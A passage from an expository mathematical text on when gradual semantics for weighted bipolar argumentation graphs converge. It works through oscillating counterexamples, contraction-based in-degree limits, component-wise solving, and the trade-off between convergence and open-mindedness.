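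Once $a$ has dropped below 1/2, the slope is only −0.2, since an argument of weight 0.9 has little room to rise. A full cycle of two rounds multiplies the distance between $a$ and 1 by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the strengths approach a complete flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1). For general weights $v>w$, the factor is $1-(v-w)^2$. Weights of 0.55 and 0.5 therefore lead to the same flip, although the distance shrinks by only 0.25% every two rounds. The flip doesn't occur if the weights are equal, because the aggregates are then zero from the start.

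Quadratic energy gives a milder oscillation. Its fixed point is at about (0.736, 0.264), where the slope is −1.14, just steep enough for small errors to grow. They stop growing because the formula squares the aggregate. In the state (0.565, 0.435), the aggregate of $a$ is −0.13, whose square is only 0.017, so $a$ returns almost exactly to its weight even if the state differs slightly. For weights that add up to 1, the slope passes −1 when the larger weight exceeds about 0.83. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the updates still converge, but slowly.

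The difference matters to someone who wants only to rank the arguments. Under quadratic energy, $a$ is stronger than $b$ in every round, but under DF-QuAD their ranking reverses every round. The standard definition leaves all four strengths undefined, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

The Euler-based and MLP-based formulas both converge on this pair, to (0.869, 0.175) and (0.825, 0.175) respectively. Each update leaves only 18% of an error in the gap between the arguments with the Euler-based formula, and 29% with the MLP-based formula. Both fail to converge only on larger graphs.

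### What if the arguments take turns?

If updating both strengths at once causes the overshoot, we might update $b$ only after $a$ has its new strength. Under DF-QuAD with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the rounds then give (0.180, 0.172), (0.893, 0.749), (0.770, 0.119) and (0.314, 0.275). The strengths are spiralling in towards (0.643, 0.357), although they look chaotic, and the error shrinks by about 10% per round on average.

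Unfortunately, turns can also make the verdict depend on the order. Take the two certain claims from the last section, "buy" and "sell", with weights of 1 and mutual attacks. If "buy" updates first, it falls to 0 and "sell" stays at 1. If "sell" updates first, "sell" loses. A verdict that depends on which claim somebody typed in first is hardly better than no verdict. Nor do turns always stop the oscillation, since a single argument of weight 1 that attacks itself alternates between 1 and 0 under DF-QuAD and has nobody to take turns with. (Moving every argument only part of the way towards its new strength is a different remedy, and it leads to the continuous version.)

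### A test for divergence

Mossakowski and Neuhaus turn the pair into a family of graphs by replacing $a$ with a group of $k$ arguments of weight $v$, and $b$ with a group of $k$ arguments of lower weight $w$. Every argument attacks all members of its own group, including itself, and supports all members of the other group. Each argument thus has $k$ attackers and $k$ supporters, so its in-degree is $2k$.

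All members of a group have the same weight and the same parents, so they always have the same strength, and we can still write $a$ and $b$ for the two strengths. With a sum aggregate, the only change is that the aggregates become $k(b-a)$ and $k(a-b)$, so the same gap between $a$ and $b$ produces larger aggregates when the groups are larger.

Write $f(w,A)$ for the strength that the influence step gives to an argument of weight $w$ with aggregate $A$. Theorem 18 in the 2018 paper states that updating diverges on this graph if

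$$f\big(w,\;k(v-w)\big)\;\ge\; f\big(v,\;-k(v-w)\big).$$

The left side is the weaker group's strength after one round, and the right side is the stronger group's. So updating never settles if the weaker group catches up with or overtakes the stronger one in the first round.

The published proof follows the strengths of the two groups separately by induction. It is shorter to follow the gap between them. Let $d_j$ be the strength of the first group minus that of the second after $j$ rounds, so that

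$$d_{j+1}=f(v,-k\,d_j)-f(w,k\,d_j).$$

Increasing the gap in one round reduces the gap in the next or leaves it unchanged, because the first group receives more attack and the second group receives more support. After a gap of exactly zero, both groups return to their weights, so the next gap is $v-w$.

Now start from $d_0=v-w$. By assumption, $d_1\le0$. Since $d_1$ is at most zero, the gap that follows it is at least the gap that follows zero, so $d_2\ge v-w=d_0$. From $d_2\ge d_0$ we get $d_3\le d_1$, from that $d_4\ge d_2$, and so on:

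$$\dots\le d_3\le d_1\le 0< v-w=d_0\le d_2\le d_4\le\dots$$

Two successive gaps always differ by at least $v-w$, so the strengths can't converge. The even and odd rounds start apart and can only move further apart or stay where they are, whereas in the convergence proof for the h-categorizer they approached each other from above and below.

The inequality is sufficient for oscillation but not necessary. Under quadratic energy with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the weaker argument reaches 0.451 after the first round and the stronger one falls to 0.549. The weaker argument remains weaker, but the strengths still oscillate.

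### Why adding up the parents always fails somewhere

Theorem 19 shows that the inequality can be satisfied however cautious the influence step is. The idea is to make the groups larger and bring the two weights closer together while keeping $k(v-w)$ at a constant value $\varepsilon$. The total push on each argument then stays the same, while the distance that the weaker group has to make up shrinks towards zero.

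Fix a weight $w$ strictly between 0 and 1 and an amount of support $\varepsilon>0$. Support raises strength, so $f(w,\varepsilon)=w+r$ for some positive $r$. Choose $k$ large enough that $\varepsilon/k\le r$, and set $v=w+\varepsilon/k$. Then the weaker group rises to $w+r$, which is at least $v$. The stronger group starts at $v$ and has a negative aggregate, so it ends no higher than $v$. The weaker group is now at least as strong as the other, so Theorem 18 applies.

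For example, the Euler-based formula raises a weight of 0.4 to 0.4545 when the aggregate is 0.3. Groups of six with weights 0.45 and 0.4 are therefore enough, since 0.3/6 = 0.05 is less than the rise of 0.0545. This estimate is wasteful, because it ignores how far the stronger group falls. The family's smallest failing groups for each formula are as follows, with weights that satisfy the inequality:

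| Influence step | Arguments per group | In-degree | Weights $v$ and $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in DF-QuAD | 1 | 2 | 1/2 and 2/5 |
| Quadratic energy | 1 | 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Extended h-categorizer | 1 | 2 | 3/4 and 1/4 |
| Euler-based | 3 | 6 | 1/2 and 2/5 |
| MLP-based | 3 | 6 | 1/2 and 2/5 |
| Damped linear, $w+A/\delta$ | $\delta/2$, rounded up | $\delta$ or $\delta+1$ | any two different weights |

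Most of the table comes from Mossakowski and Neuhaus, with two changes. They list groups of two for the extended h-categorizer, although groups of one are enough in their opening example. The MLP-based semantics appeared after their paper, so its row comes from putting its formula into their inequality. In the damped linear semantics, strengths can be any real number and $\delta$ is a whole number that the user chooses. Doubling $\delta$ only doubles the group size needed to prevent convergence.

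The Euler-based semantics provably converges up to in-degree 4, so the counterexample's in-degree of 6 is close to the lowest possible. With three arguments per group and weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the first round gives strengths of 0.4527 and 0.4545, so the weaker group overtakes the stronger by less than 0.002. The swings then widen over about two hundred rounds until the strengths alternate between (0.586, 0.326) and (0.390, 0.552).

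Theorem 20 shows that no well-behaved semantics that combines an argument's parents by summing converges on every graph. The proof needs only two of the conditions that define "well-behaved". A zero aggregate must leave the weight unchanged, and a larger aggregate must give a larger strength, except perhaps at the ends of the scale. Few people would want to give up either condition. The proof doesn't use continuity, so smoothing the formula can't avoid this result.

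A more elaborate aggregate may not prevent oscillation either. Alfano and colleagues propose two semantics in which the sum counts for less when attackers and supporters are evenly balanced. The theorem doesn't cover them because they don't use a plain sum, but they fail to converge on a graph of in-degree 2, where one pair of strengths alternates between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The pair with weights 1 and 0 produces these same values. One of the two formulas isn't differentiable at some points, and the oscillation remains after Alfano and colleagues smooth them.

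### Do such graphs occur in real debates?

The graphs in this family seem unlike any real debate, because every argument attacks itself and its own side while supporting the other side. A reader could reasonably treat Theorem 20 as a curiosity.

One could dismiss the whole family on the grounds that all its members attack themselves, and an argument that defeats itself is no real threat to others. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes a long-standing complaint that Dung's theory can leave an argument unaccepted merely because a self-attacking argument attacks it. The handbook also presents a variant of the theory that counts self-attackers as refuted from the start.

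The same oscillation can occur without self-attacks. We can remove them from the pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1 by making two copies of each argument and having each copy attack the other copy of the same argument instead of itself. The first copy of $a$ and the first copy of $b$ support each other, and so do the second copies. Every argument still has one attacker and one supporter with the same strengths as before, so the numbers in the table of rounds stay the same.

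The new graph looks like an ordinary debate about whether to buy a stock. The case for buying consists of two claims, that profits will grow and that the new management is competent. These claims support each other, because competent managers make growth more likely and growth is a sign of competent managers. The case for selling consists of the claims that profits will shrink and that the management is incompetent, which also support each other. The two claims about profits attack each other, and so do the two about management. Both sides have argued well about profits (weight 0.9) but have hardly any evidence about management (weight 0.1).

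Under DF-QuAD, the strengths in this debate never converge. In the first round, both profit claims fall to 0.18 because each has a strong rival and a weak supporter, while both management claims rise to 0.82 because each has a strong supporter and a weak rival. In the next round the profit claims are high and the management claims low, and the swings widen toward the full range from 0 to 1. Under quadratic energy, the same four claims oscillate between the values in the table.

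The strengths can oscillate even if the two sides aren't perfectly matched, but the dispute must be fairly even. If we lower the weight of "profits will shrink" from 0.9 to 0.6, the strengths still flip under DF-QuAD. At 0.5 they converge, with both claims for buying at 1 and both claims for selling at 0.

We can copy the larger groups in the same way. The Euler-based counterexample becomes a debate between two camps of six claims, where three allies support each claim and three opponents attack it. Theorem 20 therefore still holds if we ban self-attacks, and even if we ban all attacks between allies. The density of the graph remains somewhat artificial, since every claim needs six incoming edges before the Euler-based formula fails.

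However, the theorem guarantees only that each formula fails to converge on at least one graph with suitable weights, not that such graphs are common. Alfano and colleagues ran their two semantics on 3,000 benchmark graphs with between 100 and 3,000 arguments and random weights, and at least 95% converged. This is only partly reassuring, because up to 150 of the graphs may still have failed to converge, and random weights are a poor model of a debate in which both sides have picked their best arguments.

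How the graph is built probably matters more than such percentages. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) have language models generate arguments from the point of view of each speaker in a debate transcript. Each new argument attacks or supports exactly one argument on the level above, so the graph is a tree with the final claim at its root, and DF-QuAD needs only one pass. In their separate method for checking facts against retrieved documents, when two items contradict each other, only the more credible one attacks the other. Credibility therefore falls along every attack, which again rules out cycles.

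Both designs avoid the oscillation by removing the mutual attacks. In the stock debate, somebody would have to decide beforehand which profit claim may attack the other. A credibility score might rate the two claims equally, and Han and colleagues' method would then draw no attack between them. For graphs that may contain cycles, Han and colleagues switch to the continuous version of quadratic energy.

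## Which conditions guarantee convergence to a single verdict?

In every oscillating example so far, the updates turn some error in the strengths into an error at least as large with the opposite sign. If no update on a graph can do this, the strengths should converge, whatever the graph's mix of attacks and supports. The proof takes only a few lines, but finding out how much error each formula can pass on is harder, and the usual estimates are often far too high.

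### The contraction principle

Let the distance $d(s,t)$ between two lists of strengths be the largest difference on any single argument. The lists (0.9, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.3), for example, are 0.3 apart. An update function $F$ is a *contraction* if there is a constant $\lambda$ below 1 such that

$$d(F(s),F(t))\le\lambda\,d(s,t)\quad\text{for all }s\text{ and }t.$$

The contraction principle states that such a function has exactly one fixed point and that updating reaches it from every start. Brouwer's theorem already gives us one fixed point $s^*$. If $t^*$ were another, then

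$$d(s^*,t^*)=d(F(s^*),F(t^*))\le\lambda\,d(s^*,t^*),$$

which is possible only if the distance is zero. Since an update leaves $s^*$ where it is, each round also brings the current strengths closer to it:

$$d(s^{(k)},s^*)\le\lambda^k\,d(s^{(0)},s^*)\le\lambda^k.$$

The last step holds because two strengths can't differ by more than 1. (Textbooks usually prove existence too, by showing that the steps shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite distance. That proof doesn't need Brouwer's theorem.)

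### How much error can one update pass on?

To apply the principle, we need a value of $\lambda$ for a given graph. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the smallest number $L$ such that changing the input by $e$ never changes the output by more than $Le$. For a smooth function of one variable, it is the steepest slope.

Suppose no parent of argument $i$ changes by more than $e$, and let $D_i$ be the argument's in-degree, the number of its attackers and supporters. A sum aggregate then changes by at most $D_ie$. The same bound holds for DF-QuAD, because changing one factor $1-s_j$ by $e$ changes its product by at most $e$, as the other factors never exceed 1. If $L_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of the influence step for an argument of weight $w_i$, the new strength changes by at most $D_iL_ie$. Updating is therefore a contraction if

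$$\lambda=\max_i D_iL_i<1.$$

Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved convergence under this condition for sum aggregates and influence steps with bounded derivatives. Potyka replaced the derivatives with Lipschitz constants, so the result also covers DF-QuAD, which uses a product aggregate and an influence step that is not differentiable at $A_i=0$. He also showed that more than $\log\varepsilon/\log\lambda$ rounds are enough to bring every strength within $\varepsilon$ of its final value.

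Under the Euler-based semantics, the slope of the influence step never exceeds 1/4, so $\lambda$ is at most 1/2 if no argument has more than two parents. Since $\log0.001/\log0.5\approx9.97$, ten rounds are then enough to compute every strength to within 0.001, even on a graph with a million arguments. With at most three parents per argument, $\lambda$ is at most 3/4 and 25 rounds are enough.

The bound can be close to the actual number of rounds. For two rivals of weight 0.99 under DF-QuAD, $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the formula gives 688 rounds, while the actual number is 617. The formula gives a higher number because it allows for a starting error of 1, and the starting error here is 0.49.

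Most programs don't calculate the contraction factor $\lambda$. They stop when the strengths barely change between iterations, which is safe for the h-categorizer but not for every contraction. The remaining error can be up to $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the last change, which is 99 times when $\lambda$ is 0.99.

Suppose two arguments of weight 0.01 support each other under DF-QuAD. Each new strength is $0.01+0.99s$, where $s$ is the partner's current strength, and the only fixed point puts both at 1. The strengths creep upwards, and after 230 rounds they change by less than 0.001 per round. A program that stops there will report 0.902. (It is a separate complaint that two nearly worthless claims can support each other all the way to 1. A contraction guarantees a single verdict, but that verdict can still be silly.)

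### In-degree limits for each formula

The steepest slope of each influence step remains to be found. DF-QuAD's influence step is linear on each side of zero, with slope $w$ below and $1-w$ above, so its constant is the larger of the two. The MLP-based formula is a logistic curve, whose slope is at most 1/4. The Euler-based formula has slope $(1-w^2)\,y/(1+y)^2$, with $y=we^A$. Since $y/(1+y)^2$ peaks at 1/4 when $y=1$, this slope is at most $(1-w^2)/4$.

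For quadratic energy, the slope of $h=A^2/(1+A^2)$ is $2A/(1+A^2)^2$. Its maximum is $3\sqrt3/8\approx0.65$, at $A=1/\sqrt3$, and the formula multiplies this by $w$ or $1-w$. With two parents, the condition is $2\times0.65\times\max(w,1-w)<1$, so every weight must lie between about 0.23 and 0.77.

The table leaves out graphs with attacks only under the h-categorizer, since those always converge.

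| Semantics | Steepest slope | In-degrees that guarantee convergence | Lowest in-degree with an oscillating graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | $\max(w,1-w)$ | 1, if no weight is 0 or 1 | 1 with weights of 1, otherwise 2 |
| Extended h-categorizer | $\max(w,1-w)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Quadratic energy | $0.65\max(w,1-w)$ | 1; also 2 for weights from 0.23 to 0.77 | 2 |
| Euler-based | $(1-w^2)/4$ | 4; also 5 for weights above 0.45 | 5 |
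| MLP-based | $1/4$ | 4 | 5 |
| Damped linear | $1/\delta$ | anything below $\delta$ | $\delta$ |

The MLP-based row needs an extra proof step, because $\lambda$ is exactly 1 when an argument has four parents. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at only one point, so an update still brings any two different lists of strengths strictly closer together. If the distance to the fixed point $s^*$ fell towards some positive number $e$ instead of 0, the successive lists would come arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to some list $p$ at distance $e$ from $s^*$, and therefore also to $F(p)$. But $F(p)$ is less than $e$ from $s^*$, and the lists always stay at least $e$ away. So the strengths converge, although without a guaranteed speed. The same reasoning covers the extended h-categorizer at weights 0 and 1.

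This fits *Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks (Including Proof Appendix)* (2020), which rates the MLP-based guarantees about as strong as the Euler-based ones and slightly stronger than those for DF-QuAD. If edges have weights, the sum of the absolute weights replaces the in-degree.

Mossakowski and Neuhaus's counterexample for the Euler-based formula has in-degree 6, and their family of graphs contains only even in-degrees, which leaves in-degree 5 open. A small change to their graph shows that convergence can also fail at in-degree 5. The modified graph has four arguments of weight 0.25 and four of weight 0.15. Each argument attacks only itself and supports all four arguments in the other group, so each has one attacker and four supporters. Under the Euler-based formula, the strengths of the two groups eventually alternate between about (0.83, 0.16) and (0.22,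 0.79).

Errors grow here for the same reason as in the pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1. If one group is too strong by $e$ and the other too weak by $e$, the errors of an argument's five parents all push its aggregate the same way, by $5e$ in total. The slope near the fixed point is about 0.24, so each update multiplies the error by about 5 × 0.24 = 1.2. The MLP-based formula oscillates on the same graph, so in-degree 4 is the exact limit for guaranteed convergence under both the Euler-based and the MLP-based formulas if the weights are free. The damped linear semantics also oscillates when each group has $\delta-1$ arguments, for every whole number $\delta \geq 2$.

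Under the Euler-based semantics, graphs without supports are guaranteed to converge even with five attackers per argument. The aggregate is never positive in these graphs, so the slope is at most $w(1-w)/(1+w)$, which never exceeds 0.172.

Potyka's Corollary 3.5 gives the condition for the Euler-based semantics as $D<\kappa/4$, where $D$ is the largest in-degree and $\kappa$ is the number by which his versions of DF-QuAD and quadratic energy divide the aggregate. The printed bound looks like a mistake for $D<4$, because the Euler-based formula has no $\kappa$ and its constant is 1/4. The same bound also appears in the conference version of the report, *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (2019).

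For quadratic energy, he uses a slope bound of 2, which is correct but larger than necessary, since 0.65 would do. With a bound of 2, convergence isn't guaranteed even for one parent unless the user damps the formula. He shows that the oscillating pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1 converges once $\kappa$ is 2.1. His bound guarantees convergence for this pair only when $\kappa$ is above 3.6, while the sharp bound of 0.65 guarantees it for any $\kappa$ above 1.17.

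Even the exact limits are low for a real debate, where a central claim can easily attract a dozen replies. Wang and Shen (2026), in *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, criticize existing semantics for applying only to acyclic graphs and special cyclic cases. But the in-degree counts all of an argument's parents, including many that can't contribute to an oscillation.

### Solving the linear case exactly

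The damped linear semantics shows how much the count can overstate the danger, because its equations have an exact solution. Let $G$ be the table of edges, with $G_{ij}=1$ if argument $j$ supports argument $i$, $-1$ if it attacks it, and 0 otherwise. A fixed point satisfies $s=w+Gs/\delta$, so

$$s=\Big(I-\tfrac1\delta G\Big)^{-1}w=w+\tfrac1\delta Gw+\tfrac1{\delta^2}G^2w+\dots,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that the inverse exists and that updating converges to this solution if every in-degree is below $\delta$. The series also has a natural reading. $Gw$ collects the direct attackers and supporters, $G^2w$ collects their own attackers and supporters, and so on, with each further step counting for less by a factor of $\delta$. An attacker of an attacker comes out positive, as it should.

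For "buy" at 0.9 and "sell" at 0.6 with $\delta=2$, the equations are $a=0.9-b/2$ and $b=0.6-a/2$. The solution is $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$. The series for "buy", $0.9-0.3+0.225-0.075+\cdots$, also adds up to 0.8.

DF-QuAD is also linear when no argument has more than one parent, so matrix inversion solves the window ring of three. That can save a lot of time when the weights are close to 1 and updating would need hundreds of rounds.

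In the linear case, we can replace the in-degree condition with an exact one. Updating converges from every start if and only if every eigenvalue of $G/\delta$ has an absolute value below 1. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches some particular direction.) For example, an argument with fifty unattacked attackers has an in-degree of 50, but if the graph has no cycles, all eigenvalues of $G/\delta$ are zero and updating converges. The attackers greatly change the target's strength, but this change does not feed back to them.

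### Solving one component at a time

The same idea works for formulas that aren't linear. A *strongly connected component* is a maximal set of arguments in which each can reach every other by following edges. Two rivals form one component, and an unattacked report about either of them forms another. Arguments on a cycle can all reach each other, so every cycle lies within a single component. We can therefore order the components and solve them one at a time, as we did with single arguments in the acyclic case.

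Kampik and colleagues call the principle behind this directionality. If no path leads from an argument $y$ to an argument $a$, adding or removing an edge into $y$ must not affect the strength of $a$. Later components therefore can't affect the strengths in earlier ones. *On SCC-recursiveness in Quantitative Argumentation* (2020) uses the same decomposition for fuzzy argumentation, in which arguments carry degrees of belief.

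By the time we reach a component, its outside parents have their final strengths and act as constants. They shift the aggregate without adding to the error, so $D_i$ needs to count only the parents inside the component. The usual procedure gives the same result even though it updates all components at once. Let $e_k$ be the largest error inside the component after $k$ rounds and $\eta_k$ the largest error among its outside parents. Then

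$$e_{k+1}\le\lambda e_k+C\eta_k$$

for some constant $C$. The outside errors $\eta_k$ go to zero and $\lambda$ is below 1, so $e_k$ goes to zero as well.

Suppose "buy" and "sell" both have weight 0.5 and attack each other. Ten unattacked reports of strength 0.1 support "buy", while five such reports support "sell" and five attack it. Each claim has an in-degree of 11, far above the Euler-based limit in the table. Inside the component, though, each has only one parent, and $\lambda$ is (1 − 0.5²)/4 ≈ 0.19. Five rounds bring both strengths within 0.001 of their final values, 0.606 for "buy" and 0.411 for "sell".

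Under DF-QuAD, outside parents can even make a component converge when it otherwise would not. The two rivals of weight 1 flip forever on their own, but suppose each also has an outside attacker of strength 0.5. DF-QuAD multiplies an argument's weight by one minus the strength of each attacker, so the outside attack halves the effect of the rival's. The equations become $a=0.5(1-b)$ and $b=0.5(1-a)$, and both strengths converge to 1/3.

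Some components converge even though $\lambda$ isn't below 1 for every argument in them. If "buy" has weight 1 and "sell" has weight 0.5 under DF-QuAD, "buy" takes on the full error of "sell", so $\lambda=1$, but "sell" takes on only half the error of "buy". If we multiply every error in "sell" by $\sqrt2$ when measuring distances, each update shrinks the distance by a factor of about 0.71, and the contraction principle applies. This generalizes the earlier observation that two rivals converge under DF-QuAD if at least one weight is below 1.

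Graphs with joint attacks first need a definition of a cycle. In *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) study disputes in which sets of assumptions jointly attack or support another assumption. They replace each joint edge with an ordinary edge from every member of the set and call the dispute acyclic if the resulting graph is acyclic. The semantics they study converge on acyclic disputes by the usual pass through the topological order. The same replacement also gives the components of a cyclic graph.

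### A test case: the DReLU semantics

In-degrees and components together let us check a recent claim about convergence. Alfano and colleagues start from a weakness of the sum aggregate. Suppose a claim of weight 1 faces two attackers of strength 1, then gains five more attackers and five supporters, all of strength 1. The dispute is now much more evenly balanced, but the sum is still −2, so quadratic energy gives the claim a strength of 0.2 in both cases.

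They therefore scale the sum down when the two sides are close. Writing $S_i^+$ for the total support of an argument and $S_i^-$ for the total attack on it, their aggregate is

$$B_i=\frac{A_i\,|A_i|}{S_i^++S_i^-},\qquad A_i=S_i^+-S_i^-,$$

with $B_i=0$ if both totals are zero. A second version divides by the larger total instead of the sum of the two. One of their two semantics feeds $B_i$ into the quadratic energy formula. The other, the *DReLU* semantics (for double rectified linear unit, a line with a cutoff at each end), simplifies to

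$$w_i+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}B_i,\quad\text{cut off at 0 and 1}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much the other arguments count. At $\gamma=1$, the claim's strength is 0 with two attackers and 0.83 with seven attackers and five supporters.

Alfano and colleagues tested this on 600 graphs, each with a single central claim. They gave the claim as many as a thousand supporters and equally many attackers, while keeping the sum near −2. The distance between the claim's weight and its strength hardly changed under the Euler-based, MLP-based and quadratic energy formulas. It shrank under their own formulas and DF-QuAD as the two sides became more balanced.

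The new aggregate makes convergence harder to guarantee, because it can magnify errors. An argument with one supporter of strength 1 has $B_i=1$. A new attacker with a strength of only 0.01 reduces this to 0.97, which is three times the attacker's strength. The aggregation constant is accordingly $3D$ for an in-degree of $D$, or $2D$ in the version that divides by the larger total. The influence step has a slope of $\gamma/2$. Multiplying the two gives the conditions in their Theorem 2, which they state for a version with smoothed corners:

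$$\gamma<\frac{2}{3D}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\gamma<\frac1D.$$

These values of $\gamma$ are small. If the largest in-degree is 10, $\gamma$ must be below 0.067 or 0.1. Since $|B_i|$ never exceeds $D$, no strength can then move more than 1/3 from its weight (or 1/2 in the version with the larger total), which greatly reduces open-mindedness.

In Alfano and colleagues' experiment with benchmark graphs, at least 95% of 3,000 graphs converged with $\gamma=1$. No graph with even one edge meets either condition at that value, so Theorem 2 explains none of those results. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and Alfano and colleagues show a graph of in-degree 2 that converges at $\gamma=2/3$, twice the limit for the first version. Running time in the experiment grew more slowly than the number of arguments, which suggests that the graphs that converged did so quickly.

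Theorem 3 makes the stronger claim that the smoothed DReLU semantics converges for every positive $\gamma$ if every argument belongs to at most one cycle. Two arguments that attack each other meet this condition, but their strengths can oscillate. If both have weight 1 and $\gamma=4$, an attacker of strength $s$ gives an aggregate of $-s$ and, without smoothing, a new strength of $1-2s$, cut off at 0. Starting from (1, 1), the strengths alternate between (0, 0) and (1, 1) forever. Smoothing the corners only changes the upper value to about 0.997. The theorem has no condition on the weights that would exclude this graph, so it can't be true as stated.

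The choice $\gamma=4$ may be extreme, since Alfano and colleagues vary $\gamma$ only up to 3 in their own tests, but without smoothing the same two rivals oscillate for every $\gamma$ from 2 upwards. The version that divides by both totals can fail even at $\gamma=1$, which gives an argument's own weight and the other arguments equal importance.

Suppose a company receives an anonymous email saying that somebody has hacked its mail server. The tip has weight 0, because nobody knows who sent it, and it supports the claim that the server has been hacked, which has weight 0.4. That claim attacks the tip, since a hacked server can send fake emails. A colleague who thinks she recognises the writing style supports the tip with strength 0.3, and a clean security scan attacks the hacking claim with strength 1. The graph has only one cycle, but at $\gamma=1$ the strengths repeat every four rounds:

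| Round | Tip | Hacking claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0 |

A weaker version of Theorem 3 holds. If every argument belongs to at most one cycle, each component is a single argument or a simple ring, so no argument has more than one parent inside its component. The aggregation constant for that parent is at most 3, or 2 in the version with the larger total. The semantics therefore converges whenever $\gamma$ is below 2/3, or below 1 in the larger-total version, no matter how many parents an argument has outside its component. At $\gamma=0.6$, the tip settles at 0.023 and the hacking claim at 0.120.

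## Which semantics converge on every graph, and what do they give up?

A single new reply can push an argument over an in-degree limit, and a convergence guarantee that depends on the limit then no longer applies. A few semantics need no such limit because their updates shrink errors on any graph, with any mix of attacks and supports. The first of these semantics achieved this by ignoring most of an argument's parents.

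### Counting only the strongest attacker and supporter

Mossakowski and Neuhaus replace the sum with the *top* aggregate,

$$A_i=\max_{j\in\mathrm{Sup}(i)}s_j-\max_{j\in\mathrm{Att}(i)}s_j,$$

where the maximum is 0 if there are no supporters or no attackers. Suppose no parent's strength changes by more than $e$. The strongest supporter keeps at least its old strength minus $e$, so the first maximum can't fall by more than $e$. Swapping the two states shows that it can't rise by more than $e$ either, and the same goes for the attackers. The aggregate therefore changes by at most $2e$, whether the argument has two parents or two thousand.

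If the slope of the influence step is bounded by a constant below 1/2, the update is a contraction on every graph. The Euler-based slope is at most 1/4, so the *max Euler-based* semantics has a contraction factor of at most 1/2, and ten rounds give an accuracy of 0.001 on any graph, not just those with at most two parents per argument. On the graph with two groups of three arguments and weights of 0.5 and 0.4, where the ordinary Euler-based strengths oscillate, the max Euler-based strengths converge to 0.488 and 0.413. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove the same for the damped linear formula with $\delta>2$ and for a variant that maps its strengths into the range from −1 to 1. These were the first semantics known to converge on every graph with both attacks and supports.

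Mossakowski and Neuhaus concede that many researchers find it unintuitive to count only the strongest parent on each side. They defend it with an example from Amgoud and colleagues, in which a Fields medallist asserts something, three students deny it, and most of us would believe the medallist. They also mention Wikipedia, which favours expert arguments over a larger number of less informed ones. This defence is weaker when the parents are equally strong. If three independent witnesses of equal credibility contradict Ann about the window, the second and third have no effect.

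Ignoring the weaker parents isn't enough for convergence either, because the influence step also has to be gentle. In the oscillating pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1, every argument has one attacker and one supporter, so the top aggregate is the same as the sum, and the linear and quadratic influence steps oscillate exactly as before.

### How far can a strength move?

A gentle influence step limits how much the other arguments can matter. Let $f(w,A)$ again be the strength that the influence step gives to weight $w$ and aggregate $A$, let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant, and suppose that no aggregate is larger than $B$ in absolute value. Potyka uses the fact that a zero aggregate leaves the weight unchanged, so that

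$$|f(w,A)-w|=|f(w,A)-f(w,0)|\le L\,|A|\le LB.$$

For max Euler-based, $L$ is 1/4 and $B$ is 1, so no strength can end more than 0.25 from its weight. The real range is narrower. Rearranging the Euler-based formula gives

$$f(w,A)-w=\frac{w(1-w)(e^A-1)}{1+we^A},$$

and with $A$ between −1 and 1 this is at most 0.20 upwards and 0.13 downwards. A claim of weight 0.9 can't fall below 0.857. The MLP-based influence step has the same maximum slope of 1/4, so combining it with the top aggregate also gives convergence on every graph. That combination treats attack and support alike and can move a strength by up to 0.245, which nearly uses up the bound.

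Potyka illustrates the cost with a claim of weight 0.9 and 1, 10 or 100 attackers, each also of weight 0.9. (He rounds his results up, so some of his figures are 0.001 higher than those below.)

| Aggregate and influence step | 1 attacker | 10 attackers | 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, Euler-based | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Top, Euler-based | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Sum, quadratic energy, $\kappa=1$ | 0.497 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
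| Top, quadratic energy, $\kappa=1$ | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Sum, quadratic energy, $\kappa=5$ | 0.872 | 0.212 | 0.003 |
| Top, quadratic energy, $\kappa=5$ | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.872 |

Potyka calls a semantics *open-minded* if enough attackers can bring any argument's strength arbitrarily close to 0 and enough supporters can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The quadratic energy model with sum aggregation is open-minded, but neither version of the Euler-based semantics is. In the ordinary Euler-based version, attackers cannot push an argument's strength below $w^2$, where $w$ is its initial weight, so an argument with $w = 0.9$ always keeps a strength of at least 0.81.

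In *A Gradual Semantic to Model Opinion using Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, Dupuis de Tarlé (2023) models a person's opinion as the strength of the issue in a graph of the arguments that person knows. If every argument starts at 0.5, the Euler-based formula confines all opinions to the range from 0.25 to 1. A model of how people become extremists, or of how close a scientific community gets to the truth, then can't represent opinions below 0.25.

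Potyka calls $\kappa$, the number that divides the aggregate, the *conservativeness parameter*. Raising it lowers the slope, which improves the convergence guarantee but weakens the influence of other arguments. Under DF-QuAD, whose aggregate lies between −1 and 1, an argument's strength can move at most $1/\kappa$ of the way from its weight to 0 or 1. Potyka's general guarantee for DF-QuAD requires $\kappa$ to exceed the largest in-degree, so the strength of a claim with weight 0.9 and ten parents must stay above 0.81.

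Quadratic energy stays open-minded for any fixed $\kappa$, since its sum can grow without limit. But to keep the convergence guarantee, $\kappa$ has to grow with the in-degree, and then a claim of weight 0.9 never falls below 0.23, however many attackers it has. Since $\kappa$ applies to the whole graph, it also weakens unattacked parents that could never take part in an oscillation.

### Why full open-mindedness is out of reach

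Potyka observed that all the convergence guarantees then known for cyclic graphs with attacks and supports seemed to require giving up open-mindedness. For semantics that give each argument a single number and update it in rounds, a short argument explains why.

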